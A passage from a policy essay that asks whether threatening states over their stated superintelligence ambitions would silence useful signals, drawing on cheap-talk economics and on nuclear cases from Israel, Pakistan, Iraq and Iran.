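Ignoring a stated aim could also encourage the state that announced it. If a leader announces a bid for dominance and no other government objects, he has reason to think the bid carries little risk, and he spends more on it. Backing down then becomes harder for him at home. A threat that arrives only when the project is nearly finished may look like a bluff, because the state making it tolerated everything that came before. People who make this argument often cite foreign governments' discounting of Hitler's declared aims in the 1930s, though people remember that case because he acted on them.

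Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar argument about conduct. They want states to escalate gradually against a racing rival, signalling growing discomfort, so that the rival learns early where the danger lies.

The argument gives governments a stronger reason to pay attention to announcements than to take them at face value. A government can object to an announcement, ask what it means or watch the project more closely without appearing to tolerate it. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". If Beijing took such remarks literally, it would have to conclude that the United States was already bidding for dominance.

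Americans reading Chinese statements face the same problem. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) quotes Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, as saying that "the ultimate goal is ASI", or artificial superintelligence. From this and official policy, it infers that the Communist Party considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) both attainable and necessary. Rendall and colleagues (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. All three could be right, because a state can want AGI without racing for it. But someone who had read only Wu's words would probably have wrongly guessed that China was racing.

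### Attention or threats

Most people who value stated aims want governments to do nothing more aggressive than pay attention to them. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* recommends closer scrutiny of Chinese research and government support for other routes to general AI. Remler uses Beijing's published plans to explain what the Party wants, but he thinks Washington should judge the danger by what Chinese systems can do. He proposes official risk assessments within 72 hours of a model's release, monthly meetings with allies and a public report twice a year.

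Mazarr, a RAND political scientist who co-wrote Rehman and colleagues' critique of MAIM, goes furthest in separating watching a programme from threatening it. He wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI programmes, and expects this intelligence to become more important than intelligence on foreign armies. He also wants Washington and Beijing to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

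The backfire argument barely applies to this group, because DeepSeek loses nothing when an analyst in Canberra reads its job adverts. It does apply when that attention leads to penalties. Remler wants the twice-yearly reports to inform "policy action", and he criticises Washington for sanctioning no Chinese AI developer since 2024. A company that expected its job adverts to help put it on a sanctions list would write them more carefully.

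Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to using statements to justify threats, since they cite Amodei's and Altman's public remarks as evidence that companies plan an intelligence recursion. But they would still make the threat conditional on the recursion itself. They call "AGI" a "vacuous" threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations. In their view, a stated aim helps to show that a threat is needed, but whether the threat is carried out depends on the rival's conduct.

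### Can threats win transparency?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the worry about secrecy by building on a claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that threats give states leverage to demand inspections. They think states would rather see into each other's projects than run an all-out race that each side treats as an emergency. Under the threat of sabotage, states could agree to let others verify where their chips are, or to admit inspectors who use AI to examine data centres. In their view, a state that hardened its sites and refused these checks would confirm its bad intentions.

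Abecassis had called the original claim circular five months earlier. In the MIRI paper he lists seven conditions for deterrence to work, one of which is that the threatening state can monitor the red line. A recursion would take place inside data centres, on chips that might have been doing ordinary work the day before, so a rival could hardly monitor it without the inspections it was trying to obtain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer him on how fast a recursion would go and on whether sabotage would do enough damage to deter, but they do not directly address the circularity.

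Their essay suggests an answer. They say deterrence can begin with measures states can take on their own, including spying, and later develop into international verification. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "enough", and no rival has shown any interest in testing that threshold. On this account, a vague red line monitored by spies leads to the first inspections, which then make a more precise line possible.

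Whether this works depends on how often the spies are wrong. Suppose they detect a forbidden project with probability d and mistake a permitted project for a forbidden one with probability f, and that the rival then does damage L. Crossing the line raises a state's expected loss by

(d − f)L

If spies cannot tell the two kinds of project apart, d equals f and the threat deters nobody, however large L is. This is the extreme case of Abecassis's objection. With the invented values d = 0.5, f = 0.4 and L = 100, a state that crosses the line expects to lose 50 and a state that respects it expects to lose 40, so the threat adds only 10 to the expected loss from crossing. But the state that respects the line would accept inspections that reliably cleared it if the burden was less than 40. Poor intelligence therefore weakens the threat as a deterrent but gives states with permitted projects more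 reason to admit inspectors.

But the threatening state has to look ready to hit four in every ten harmless projects. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's AI progress good enough to justify starting a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Quiet sabotage is a more believable threat but does less damage. If L is 10, the harmless state expects to lose only 4, and it may well decide that it would lose more by letting foreign inspectors near its methods.

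Similarly, how much a refusal to allow inspections should raise suspicion depends on how much more likely a state bidding for dominance is to refuse than a harmless one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is bidding for dominance, and that a state making such a bid would refuse inspections nine times out of ten. If only one harmless state in ten would refuse, a refusal raises the estimate to 69%. If six in ten would refuse because they fear that inspectors will steal their methods, it raises the estimate only to 27%.

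Harmless states may also have good reasons to harden their sites. As part of a policy of restraint, Mazarr advises the United States to hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to destroy it in a first strike. An American government that followed this advice would match half of Hendrycks and Khoja's description of a belligerent state. Nearly all the evidence of belligerence would then have to come from the other half, a refusal to negotiate or admit inspectors.

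A government might be tempted to threaten over words because a red line drawn at announcements meets two of Abecassis's conditions, being easy to monitor and easy to explain. It fails another, that a state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line, because a state can build superintelligence without announcing it. Abecassis would put the line much earlier, where states make advanced chips or gather large amounts of computing power in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, though he accepts that such a line would delay some of AI's benefits.

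Hendrycks and Khoja allow that earlier red lines may turn out to be necessary, and expect transparency to make them enforceable. So the two sides differ mainly over what should come first. Abecassis has the better case on that question, because a red line that outsiders can already monitor does not depend on a rival agreeing to inspections. The reply still holds that threats can bring inspectors into states with little to hide and little worth stealing, but neither the United States nor China fits that description very well.

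Inspections won by threats would still miss part of what a stated aim reveals. Inspectors could discover that AIs at a site were designing their successors with hardly any people involved. They would learn much less about whether the government behind the site wanted a commercial lead or a strategic monopoly, and the threat that got them in would have given that government a reason to stop discussing its aims. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this loss, since they want to stop a recursion whatever its purpose.

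## Whether stated aims still tell rivals anything once they are punished

Whether stated aims are worth protecting depends on how much a rival can learn from them. A government can falsely deny that it wants a strategic monopoly, or falsely boast that it does. Economists call such statements cheap talk because making them carries no penalty and binds no one, so a listener has to ask why the speaker would make them if they were false.

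### When costless words inform

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only with high ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer learns nothing from asking.

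Most speakers fall in between, wanting to exaggerate a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such speakers can still inform listeners, but only vaguely. Suppose an AI company's progress towards superintelligence lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each company wants listeners to think it is 0.1 further along than it is. Exact figures are useless, because companies would add 0.1, listeners would subtract it, and companies would then add more. But listeners can learn something if companies below 0.3 say "early" and the rest say "advanced". They then guess 0.15 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. A company at exactly 0.3 would like them to guess 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either guess, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Companies below 0.3 prefer "early" and those above prefer "advanced", so nobody gains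 by lying. If companies wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, listeners would learn nothing even from two vague words.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon imagines a state deciding how much of a disputed interest to seize from another. The other state first announces what it would fight for. If the announcement itself carries no penalty, that state will say whatever leads to the smallest seizure, whether or not it would really fight. The first state knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. This reasoning applies most directly to reassurance about AI. Whatever its real aims, a state that fears sabotage wants its rival to think they are modest, so the rival learns nothing from being told so.

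An alarming statement is more believable because a state that made it falsely might bring trouble on itself for no gain. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives a case from 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary, and Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not promise to stay neutral. The reply was only words and did not commit Germany to anything, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. Both governments knew that even a hint of a threat might push Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's worst enemy. Germany would not have taken that risk over something it cared little about.

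A government that admits to wanting superintelligence when it expects sabotage for saying so is more believable than one that risks nothing by admitting it. Its statement is still cheap talk in the technical sense, because the harm would come from how rivals respond. Trager explains the distinction with $100. A message that costs the sender $100 to send is a costly signal. If the message is free to send but leads the listener to take $100 from the sender, it is costless, though it can still inform the listener.

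But the governments with the most to hide may be the first to stop stating their aims. Trager also found that a determined state sometimes hides its determination even when revealing it would prevent a war. This happens when the state believes its rival is determined too but has not yet realised how serious the dispute is. A warning would probably make the rival prepare, so the state acts indifferent in the hope of catching it unprepared. Candour did go badly in 1941, when the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor because it believed the threat behind the demand.

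### Speaking to investors and rivals at once

When AI companies state their aims, investors, recruits and regulators usually hear the same words as foreign governments. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. By their test, honest public talk is possible only if the gains and losses from being truthful to each audience don't add up to a net loss for any type of speaker.

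These invented numbers illustrate the test. A company pursuing superintelligence gains 5 if investors know it. A company that isn't would gain only 1 by fooling them, because they would soon expect results it can't deliver. A foreign government does damage P to any company it believes is pursuing superintelligence. A company that is pursuing it therefore gains 5 − P by saying so rather than denying it, and one that isn't gains P − 1 by admitting that rather than pretending otherwise.

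| Damage P | What companies say in public |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | All claim to be pursuing superintelligence, so the claim means nothing |
| Between 1 and 5 | Only those pursuing it say so |
| More than 5 | None says so |

Farrell and Gibbons call the middle case mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants its bond investors to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. Neither could believe the firm in private, but it may be truthful in public because its incentive to exaggerate its wealth to investors offsets its incentive to understate it to the union. Battaglini and Makarov ran a laboratory experiment for *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes what a speaker communicates.

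This is a problem for the backfire argument, because a moderate threat can discourage empty boasts while leaving serious announcements in place. But this depends on the company needing investors. A government laboratory with a secret budget gains nothing from investors' belief, so even a small threat is enough to keep it quiet. Nor could a rival be sure of keeping P in the middle row, since it would have to know roughly how much investors are worth to each company.

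### What a rival loses

Another invented example shows how much information a threat might destroy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 states seek a strategic monopoly through AI. If rivals never punish states for announcing that aim, 60% of the seekers announce it, and so do 10% of the other 800, who are boasting or careless with words. If rivals do punish such announcements, the shares fall to 10% and 2%.

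| | Rivals don't punish announcements | Rivals punish announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers that announce | 120 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Others that announce | 80 of 800 | 16 of 800 |
| Chance that an announcer is a seeker | 60% | 56% |
| Chance that a silent state is a seeker | 10% | 19% |

A rival that hears an announcement still learns almost as much when announcements are punished. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an announcing state is a seeker equal the odds before the announcement multiplied by how many times as likely seekers are as other states to announce. The odds beforehand are 1 to 4. Without punishment, seekers are six times as likely to announce, so the odds rise to 6 to 4. With punishment, they are five times as likely, so the odds rise to 5 to 4.

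Rivals lose information because punishment cuts the number of seekers that announce their aims by five-sixths. Silence also stops being reassuring, because a silent state goes from being half as likely as the average state to be a seeker to being nearly as likely. Without punishment, a rival that could investigate any state and always find the truth would find 120 seekers by investigating the 200 announcers. With punishment, the 36 announcers include only 20 seekers, and the rival would have to investigate about 536 silent states to find another 100.

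What a rival can learn from an announcement depends on whether the threat silences boasters or seekers more. If it silences boasters more, so that 10% of seekers and 0.5% of others still announce, an announcement means an 83% chance of seeking. If seekers are more cautious, as Trager's determined states are, and only 2% of them announce against 5% of others, an announcement lowers the chance to 9%. In both cases the rival hears from at most a tenth of the seekers.

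Punishing announcements also hits some states that aren't seeking a monopoly. In the main example, 36 states still announce a bid for monopoly, but 16 of them aren't making one. A rival that struck all 36 would be wrong 44% of the time.

### Can silence give a state away?

In the example, a silent state remains hard to read, but one branch of economics predicts that silence amounts to a confession. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this branch to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. In this branch, the speaker can hold facts back but can't lie about them, whereas Sobel and Crawford's speaker can say anything.

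In Milgrom's model, a salesman describes his product to customers who can check whatever he reports. Suppose the product could have any quality from 1 to 10. If every salesman stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 5.5. A salesman with a product of quality 10 would then prove it, so customers would lower their guess for the silent ones to 5. A salesman with a 9 would do better by proving it too, and so on down the scale. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when customers assume the worst about anything a salesman withholds, and he reveals everything.

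If harmless states could prove their claims as Milgrom's salesman can, rivals could punish stated aims without losing information. Every harmless state would prove that it was harmless, and only states seeking a monopoly would stay silent. But Milgrom notes that his result takes verification to an extreme. The customer can check each fact and can also check the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows, so the customer always knows when the salesman is hiding something. A state can't prove that it has no secret AI programme the way a salesman can demonstrate a vacuum cleaner, and it is even less able to prove that it doesn't want a monopoly.

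Unravelling also stops if some speakers have nothing conclusive to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes give no clear result. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so when he is silent, buyers can't tell whether his tests went badly or were inconclusive. Many governments are like a seller with inconclusive tests, because they have no settled view of what they want from AI.

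Partial proof doesn't help much. If half of the 800 harmless states in the example could prove they were harmless, 600 silent states would remain, and the chance that any one of them was a seeker would be 33%. That chance would reach 83% only if 95% of the harmless states proved it. The unravelling argument therefore applies better to formal declarations that inspectors can check than to speeches.

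### How leaders and intelligence services read intentions

Punishing stated aims deprives rivals of information only if they were using those statements. Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on vivid evidence, above all their own meetings with the other side, and interpreted it through what they already believed. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and skills to assess.

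This complicates the argument for both sides. If leaders mostly trust their impressions of each other, Trump and Xi will base their views of each other's aims more on their summits than on anything DeepSeek tells applicants. Personal impressions have a mixed record. Neville Chamberlain left his meetings with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, while Reagan was right to see something new in Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence services that count weapons would lose little if a rival's speeches stopped, but AI capability is much harder to count than tanks, so they would have less to fall back on when judging AI programmes.

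Trager's *Diplomacy* gives talk a bigger role. He gathered data on what British officials inferred about other powers between 1855 and 1914, and found that they drew similar inferences in and out of crises. The book particularly emphasizes costless exchanges such as private talks between diplomats, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-16* (2019). Private talks could still inform rivals if a threat silenced public statements, since Trager's theory applies equally to both. Analysts outside government would lose the most, because they hear only the public statements.

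Sebastian Rosato is much more sceptical. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (*International Security*, winter 2014/15), he argues that great powers can rarely be confident that another great power means well. Intentions are private, states have reasons to conceal them, and outward signs such as arms purchases or membership of international institutions fit good and bad intentions alike. If he is right, rivals lose no reliable evidence when states stop disclosing their aims.

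Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in the same journal, defending several ways that states learn about each other, including acts of restraint that require sacrifice and the ideologies that governments share or oppose. The disagreement matters less for early warning, because Rosato is mainly concerned with whether a state can trust another's good intentions, which takes much more certainty than a warning does. In the example above, an announcement raises the chance of a bid for monopoly from 20% to 60%, which leaves a lot of doubt but is enough for a rival to know where to look.

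Even a reassurance that is sincere and believed describes only what a government wants today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies two of Fearon's explanations for war to superintelligence: states hide and misrepresent what they know, and they can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. It regards the second as the greater danger. A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone could change its mind, or lose an election, after it has superintelligence. So rivals have little reason to relax when a government says it doesn't want a monopoly, though they may still have reason to worry when it says it does.

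### How AI statements mislead

Some of the most aggressive American statements were sales pitches. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advert telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Alexandr Wang, one of MAIM's three authors and then head of the data company Scale AI, bought it the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Wang had earlier warned members of Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI. In 2018, while facing questions about a privacy scandal, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Transformer accepts that some people who talk this way sincerely believe it. But a Chinese analyst who took Wang's advert as a plan for dominance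 would be overlooking his interest in selling to the Pentagon.

In the example, these speakers raise the share of harmless states and companies that sound like seekers, and so does looser use of the vocabulary. Suppose the word "superintelligence" became so common that 60% of harmless states used it, as 60% of seekers do. A rival would then learn nothing from hearing it, and the chance that the speaker was a seeker would stay at 20%. The Trump administration's use of "super intelligence" for AI in general makes the word less informative in this way. A Chinese official who wanted to know whether Washington was seeking a monopoly would have to find some other wording that only a seeker would use.

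"AI leadership" has been vague for longer. A government can use the phrase whether it wants its factories to use more AI than anyone else's or wants to control the world. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", partly because of Beijing's policy focus. If so, "leadership" in a Chinese plan may refer to a race that American readers aren't thinking about. Sobel and Crawford's result suggests that a speaker can use a vague word honestly, but a foreign listener needs to know where the speaker draws the line between one word and the next. Everyone in the earlier example knew that "advanced" meant above 0.3, but nobody has agreed what "leadership" covers.

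Rivals also have to judge whether a company is stating its own aim or its government's. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US government might run such a project, says that private American laboratories believe they are about to develop superintelligence, and that they could be right. But in 2025 the US government had no programme to match that belief. In China too, company chiefs such as Alibaba's have been blunter than the state. Rivals who assume that every company speaks for its government will overestimate both governments' ambitions, but they still need to listen to the companies to know where the research is going.

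*America's Superintelligence Project* also claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If this is true, Beijing can compare what those companies say in public with what they say internally, so it would lose less from American silence than the example suggests.

The most striking Chinese statement of 2026 is Tang Jie's plan for self-improving AI at Z.AI. The company was making heavy losses and needed investors, so Tang may well have been boasting. But he gave the plan a budget and a schedule, and he was speaking to employees, who would notice if the money and staff never arrived. That makes the plan better evidence of the company's aims than an interview given to attract shareholders. It is weaker evidence about Beijing, which may not share his aim.

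### Has fear of rivals silenced anyone yet?

Tang, DeepSeek and Trump all made their 2026 statements more than a year after Hendrycks and colleagues published MAIM, so fear of sabotage evidently did not silence any of them. In the two-audience model, they behave like companies and governments for which P is small. That makes sense if they have heard no threats over their aims or don't believe them.

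If fear led a state or company to say less about its aims, that would be much harder to find, because there would be nothing to quote. Mild wording alone doesn't show that fear caused it. Chinese official plans were already describing AI in terms of industry and economic growth in 2017, eight years before MAIM, so MAIM can't explain that wording. A company might also drop the word "superintelligence" to calm regulators, to keep its methods from competitors or because customers dislike it.

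A convincing case that threats cause secrecy would need a dated threat and a record of what the same speaker said before and after it, ideally in both Chinese and English. If a company stopped mentioning superintelligence in public but kept discussing it privately with investors, concern about foreign rivals would be a likely reason. If it dropped the term everywhere, including in job adverts and shareholder documents, it might have changed its plans.

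## What penalties did to openness in weapons programmes and the chip trade

No one is publicly known to have carried out a threat over a stated AI aim yet, so evidence about how penalties affect openness has to come from other fields, mostly nuclear weapons. US treatment of Israel and Pakistan depended less on whether they were building a bomb than on whether they admitted having one or the US president officially found that they had one. Historians can now compare much of what officials said in private with what they said in public.

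### Israel's promise to stay invisible

From 1965 Israel repeatedly promised that it would not be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968, while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom fighter jets, the United States asked what "introduce" meant. Burr and Cohen (2014), who edited the declassified records, report that Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, thought a state introduced nuclear weapons by testing one or publicly acknowledging one. Paul Warnke, the American negotiator, thought that having all the parts of a weapon was enough. The two governments completed the sale without agreeing on a definition. Under Rabin's, Israel could build a bomb and keep its promise, as long as it neither tested the bomb nor publicly acknowledged it.

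Israel already had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), a collection of American government papers. In 1969 the Pentagon's leaders wanted to use Phantom jets as leverage over Israel. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned that failing to press Israel would involve the United States in "a conspiracy" with it. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote on a draft memo to President Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

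Nixon refused to withhold the jets. He met alone with Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, on 26 September 1969, and no record of what they agreed seems to exist. From later documents, Burr and Cohen infer that Meir promised not to test nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible, and that in return Nixon stopped pressing her. In February 1970, Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

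The American government then became secretive too. The White House ended the secret annual visits by American experts to Israel's reactor at Dimona, but it didn't tell lower-ranking officials, who in May 1970 still thought the visits could resume. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

Washington lost less information when the visits ended than it might seem. The team that went to Dimona in July 1969 complained that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. According to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*, an American intelligence report had linked the reactor to weapons as early as December 1960, but later reports treated the question as unresolved until the late 1960s. On the last day of 1967, the State Department's Near East bureau still believed that Israel had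 not started a dedicated weapons programme. Talking to Israelis had been more informative. Cohen (2020) recounts in *Duplicity and Self-Deception* that Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met senior Israeli officials in January 1965 and afterwards told American diplomats he was nearly certain the project had begun.

Israel's silence did bring some restraint. Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test, though some researchers suspect that a flash an American satellite detected over the South Atlantic in 1979 was one. Kissinger thought a secret Israeli bomb would not disturb the region, so he saw this restraint as most of what the United States needed. The Pentagon had wanted much more, including Israel's signature on the NPT and an end to the weapons programme. AI has no obvious equivalent of the open testing that Israel gave up, so a government that merely stops mentioning superintelligence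 gives its rivals nothing in exchange.

The case also differs from MAIM because Washington was a friendly power that knew roughly what Israel had and helped hide it from everyone else.

### Pakistan and the word "possess"

In 1985 Senator John Glenn wanted to make American aid to Pakistan conditional on the president certifying every year that the country neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The Reagan administration needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, so its allies in Congress passed a weaker version, named after Senator Larry Pressler. Under the Pressler Amendment, whose later text appears in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2375*, the president had to certify that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Unlike Glenn's version, it did not penalise developing a bomb. "Possess"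 was also open to interpretation, as an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn points out. A country that kept the finished parts of a bomb in separate buildings could perhaps claim not to possess one.

The amendment was one of several red lines that Washington drew for Pakistan.

| Date | What would bring a penalty | What Pakistan did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1979 | A nuclear test | Kept building its enrichment plant at Kahuta |
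| December 1982 | Assembling or testing a device, passing on the technology, violating safeguards or reprocessing fuel without them | Kept trying to buy sensitive technology abroad |
| September 1984 | Enriching uranium above 5% | Exceeded the limit by 1986 and had passed 90% by 1987, according to American intelligence |
| August 1985 | The president's failure to certify that Pakistan had no device | Denied having one |

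The early line comes from *Maintain Impediments*, a conference paper on the Carter administration. The 1982 and 1984 lines come from an American memo that the National Security Archive published. Not every line came with a clear threat. Reagan didn't directly threaten to cut aid in his 1984 letter about enrichment, according to the Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*.

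In July 1982 Reagan's envoy, Vernon Walters, confronted Pakistan's leader, General Zia, with evidence that Pakistani agents were trying to have weapon parts made abroad. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reproduces the exchange. Zia conceded in conversation that the information must be right, then called it a "total fabrication" in his written reply to Reagan. Walters concluded that Zia either didn't know the facts or was a "superb and patriotic liar". The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) reports that in 1986 Pakistani officials refused independent verification of their enrichment as an intrusion on their sovereignty. When an American official raised the 90% enrichment figure a year later, Zia laughed it off and said that Washington would have to accept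 his word.

Some American officials feared hearing the truth about what Pakistan's programme was for, because the administration could then no longer have certified that Pakistan had no bomb, and the aid for the Afghan war would have stopped. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a weapon that October. Reagan certified in 1986 and 1987, and his successor, George Bush, did so in a memorandum of October 1989. A year later, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush did not certify. The law then froze $570 million in military aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Ban, U.S. Arms Are Sold to Pakistan* (1992).

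The backfire argument tends to leave out this drawback of penalties. Because the penalty depended on an official American finding, the American government had a reason to avoid making one. Rivals are less likely to cover for each other than allies are. But a government that had promised to sabotage any state bidding for AI dominance, and that did not want a war, might also prefer not to conclude that a state was making such a bid, because it would then be obliged to act.

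Pakistan didn't stay completely silent. In early 1987, with the amendment in force, Zia said publicly that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished. This was bold, but the law punished possessing a bomb, not being able to build one.

Pakistani officials said more about their nuclear programme after the country lost American aid. In February 1992 the foreign secretary, Shahryar Khan, became the first official to acknowledge that Pakistan had the elements and know-how for a nuclear explosion, according to Time's *A Quantum Of Candor*. He said the government had frozen the programme and linked the freeze to getting American aid back. Two weeks later the minister of state for foreign affairs called the programme "entirely peaceful" in a statement that Pakistan's ambassador circulated at the United Nations (Marker, 1992). By December ministers were making increasingly bold statements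 while keeping to the official line, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NO PROMISES ON PAKISTAN'S NUCLEAR PLANS* (1992).

This is close to the before-and-after record that AI lacks, and it mostly fits the backfire argument. Pakistan denied more while it had aid to lose and admitted more once the aid had gone. But it also had other motives for admitting more. Khan wanted the aid restored, and he had to show that there was something to freeze. Pakistan also wanted India to believe in its bomb, so it had a reason to boast regardless of American law.

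The threat of losing aid may have delayed Pakistan's first nuclear test. Pakistan tested in May 1998, less than three weeks after India broke a 24-year moratorium, and President Clinton imposed sanctions on both countries (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). But Pakistan had gone nearly eight years without testing after it lost the aid, so fear of losing it can't explain those years, though hope of getting it back might explain some of them. Nothing suggests that the amendment slowed enrichment in the 1980s.

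### How often hiding works

Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons while a superpower tolerated their programmes, an advantage most states that want a secret bomb lack. In *Seeking the Bomb*, the MIT political scientist Vipin Narang sorts nuclear programmes by method. According to MIT News, he counts at least 29 states that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 that tried to build them and 10 that succeeded. Six of the ten were "sprinters", powerful enough to build weapons on their own timetable: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea used what he calls sheltered pursuit, building a bomb under the protection of a stronger ally.

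The remaining success was South Africa, which hid its programme. Switzer's (2024) review *Seeking The Bomb* reports that ten states tried to build the bomb in secret and the other nine failed. At those odds hiding looks like a poor bet, and it would clearly be the wrong choice in the earlier invented example, where a 50% chance of detection was enough to make declaring better.

Narang says that most hiders get caught along the way. One reason is that a state that puts secrecy before speed gives foreign spies more years to find its programme. Another is that hiders tend to be weaker states that need foreign equipment, and suppliers and customs officers may notice what they buy. Israeli jets destroyed Syria's above-ground, North Korean-designed reactor in 2007, when, by Narang's reckoning, it was within weeks of completion. South Africa was harder to watch because the United States had a poor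 view of the Southern Hemisphere. Washington still suspected a programme there, but had little concrete information.

Leaders take the risk partly because getting caught may not be a disaster for them. Narang thinks they often expect to lose the programme but keep power. Bashar al-Assad lost his reactor and ruled Syria for another 17 years. Many real hiders would therefore face a smaller penalty than the one in the earlier example, which makes hiding more attractive than the one-in-ten record implies.

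The record is harder to apply to AI, because the states most likely to build superintelligence, the United States and China, were both sprinters. Neither had to hide its bomb programme for fear of being stopped, although Washington did consider attacking China's. MAIM would put great powers under the kind of threat that drove weaker states to hide. Nobody knows how well a great power would hide, since Narang has no example of one that had to.

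Switzer also thinks the theory behind the categories is a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. He finds parts of it circular, because it begins with states that already want the bomb and then asks whether they face a serious threat. His criticism doesn't affect the count of ten attempts and one success, but it weakens any prediction about which states will hide next.

### Iraq and Iran

Before 1981, Iraq's nuclear work centred on Osirak, a French-supplied reactor subject to international inspection. Israel destroyed it in an air raid in June 1981. Historians disagree about how serious Iraq's plans for a weapon were before the raid, but they agree that Iraq afterwards began enriching uranium in secret, using methods that needed no reactor. Inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s but learned the extent of the secret work only after the Gulf War of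 1991.

After the Gulf War, the United Nations refused to lift sanctions on Iraq until it could show that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the problem this created for Saddam Hussein's government between 1991 and 2003. Admitting more was unlikely to end the sanctions, because each admission proved that the government had lied before, but continuing to deny everything also kept them in place.

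The clearest example came in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a huge collection of documents and admitted much more about its biological weapons. Inspectors had more information than ever, but the admissions gave them less reason to trust Iraq's later statements. Braut-Hegghammer adds that the leadership struggled to control its own officials, so even an order to cooperate might not have produced a complete account.

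When the United States invaded in 2003, Iraq no longer had the weapons it was suspected of hiding. It had still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and some scholars think its main reason in the late 1990s was to protect the security services that kept Saddam alive. The obstruction was not proof of hidden weapons, which supports the earlier point that refusing inspectors is weak evidence of a hidden programme when harmless states have their own reasons to refuse.

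In Iran, inspectors lost access after an attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, made near-daily inspections there until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). Its inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, though they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026). The IAEA can't account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, and it has never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to it last year, Reuters reported on 13 November (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran argues it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to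 attack. On 19 November, four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

### South Africa, Libya and the price of confessing

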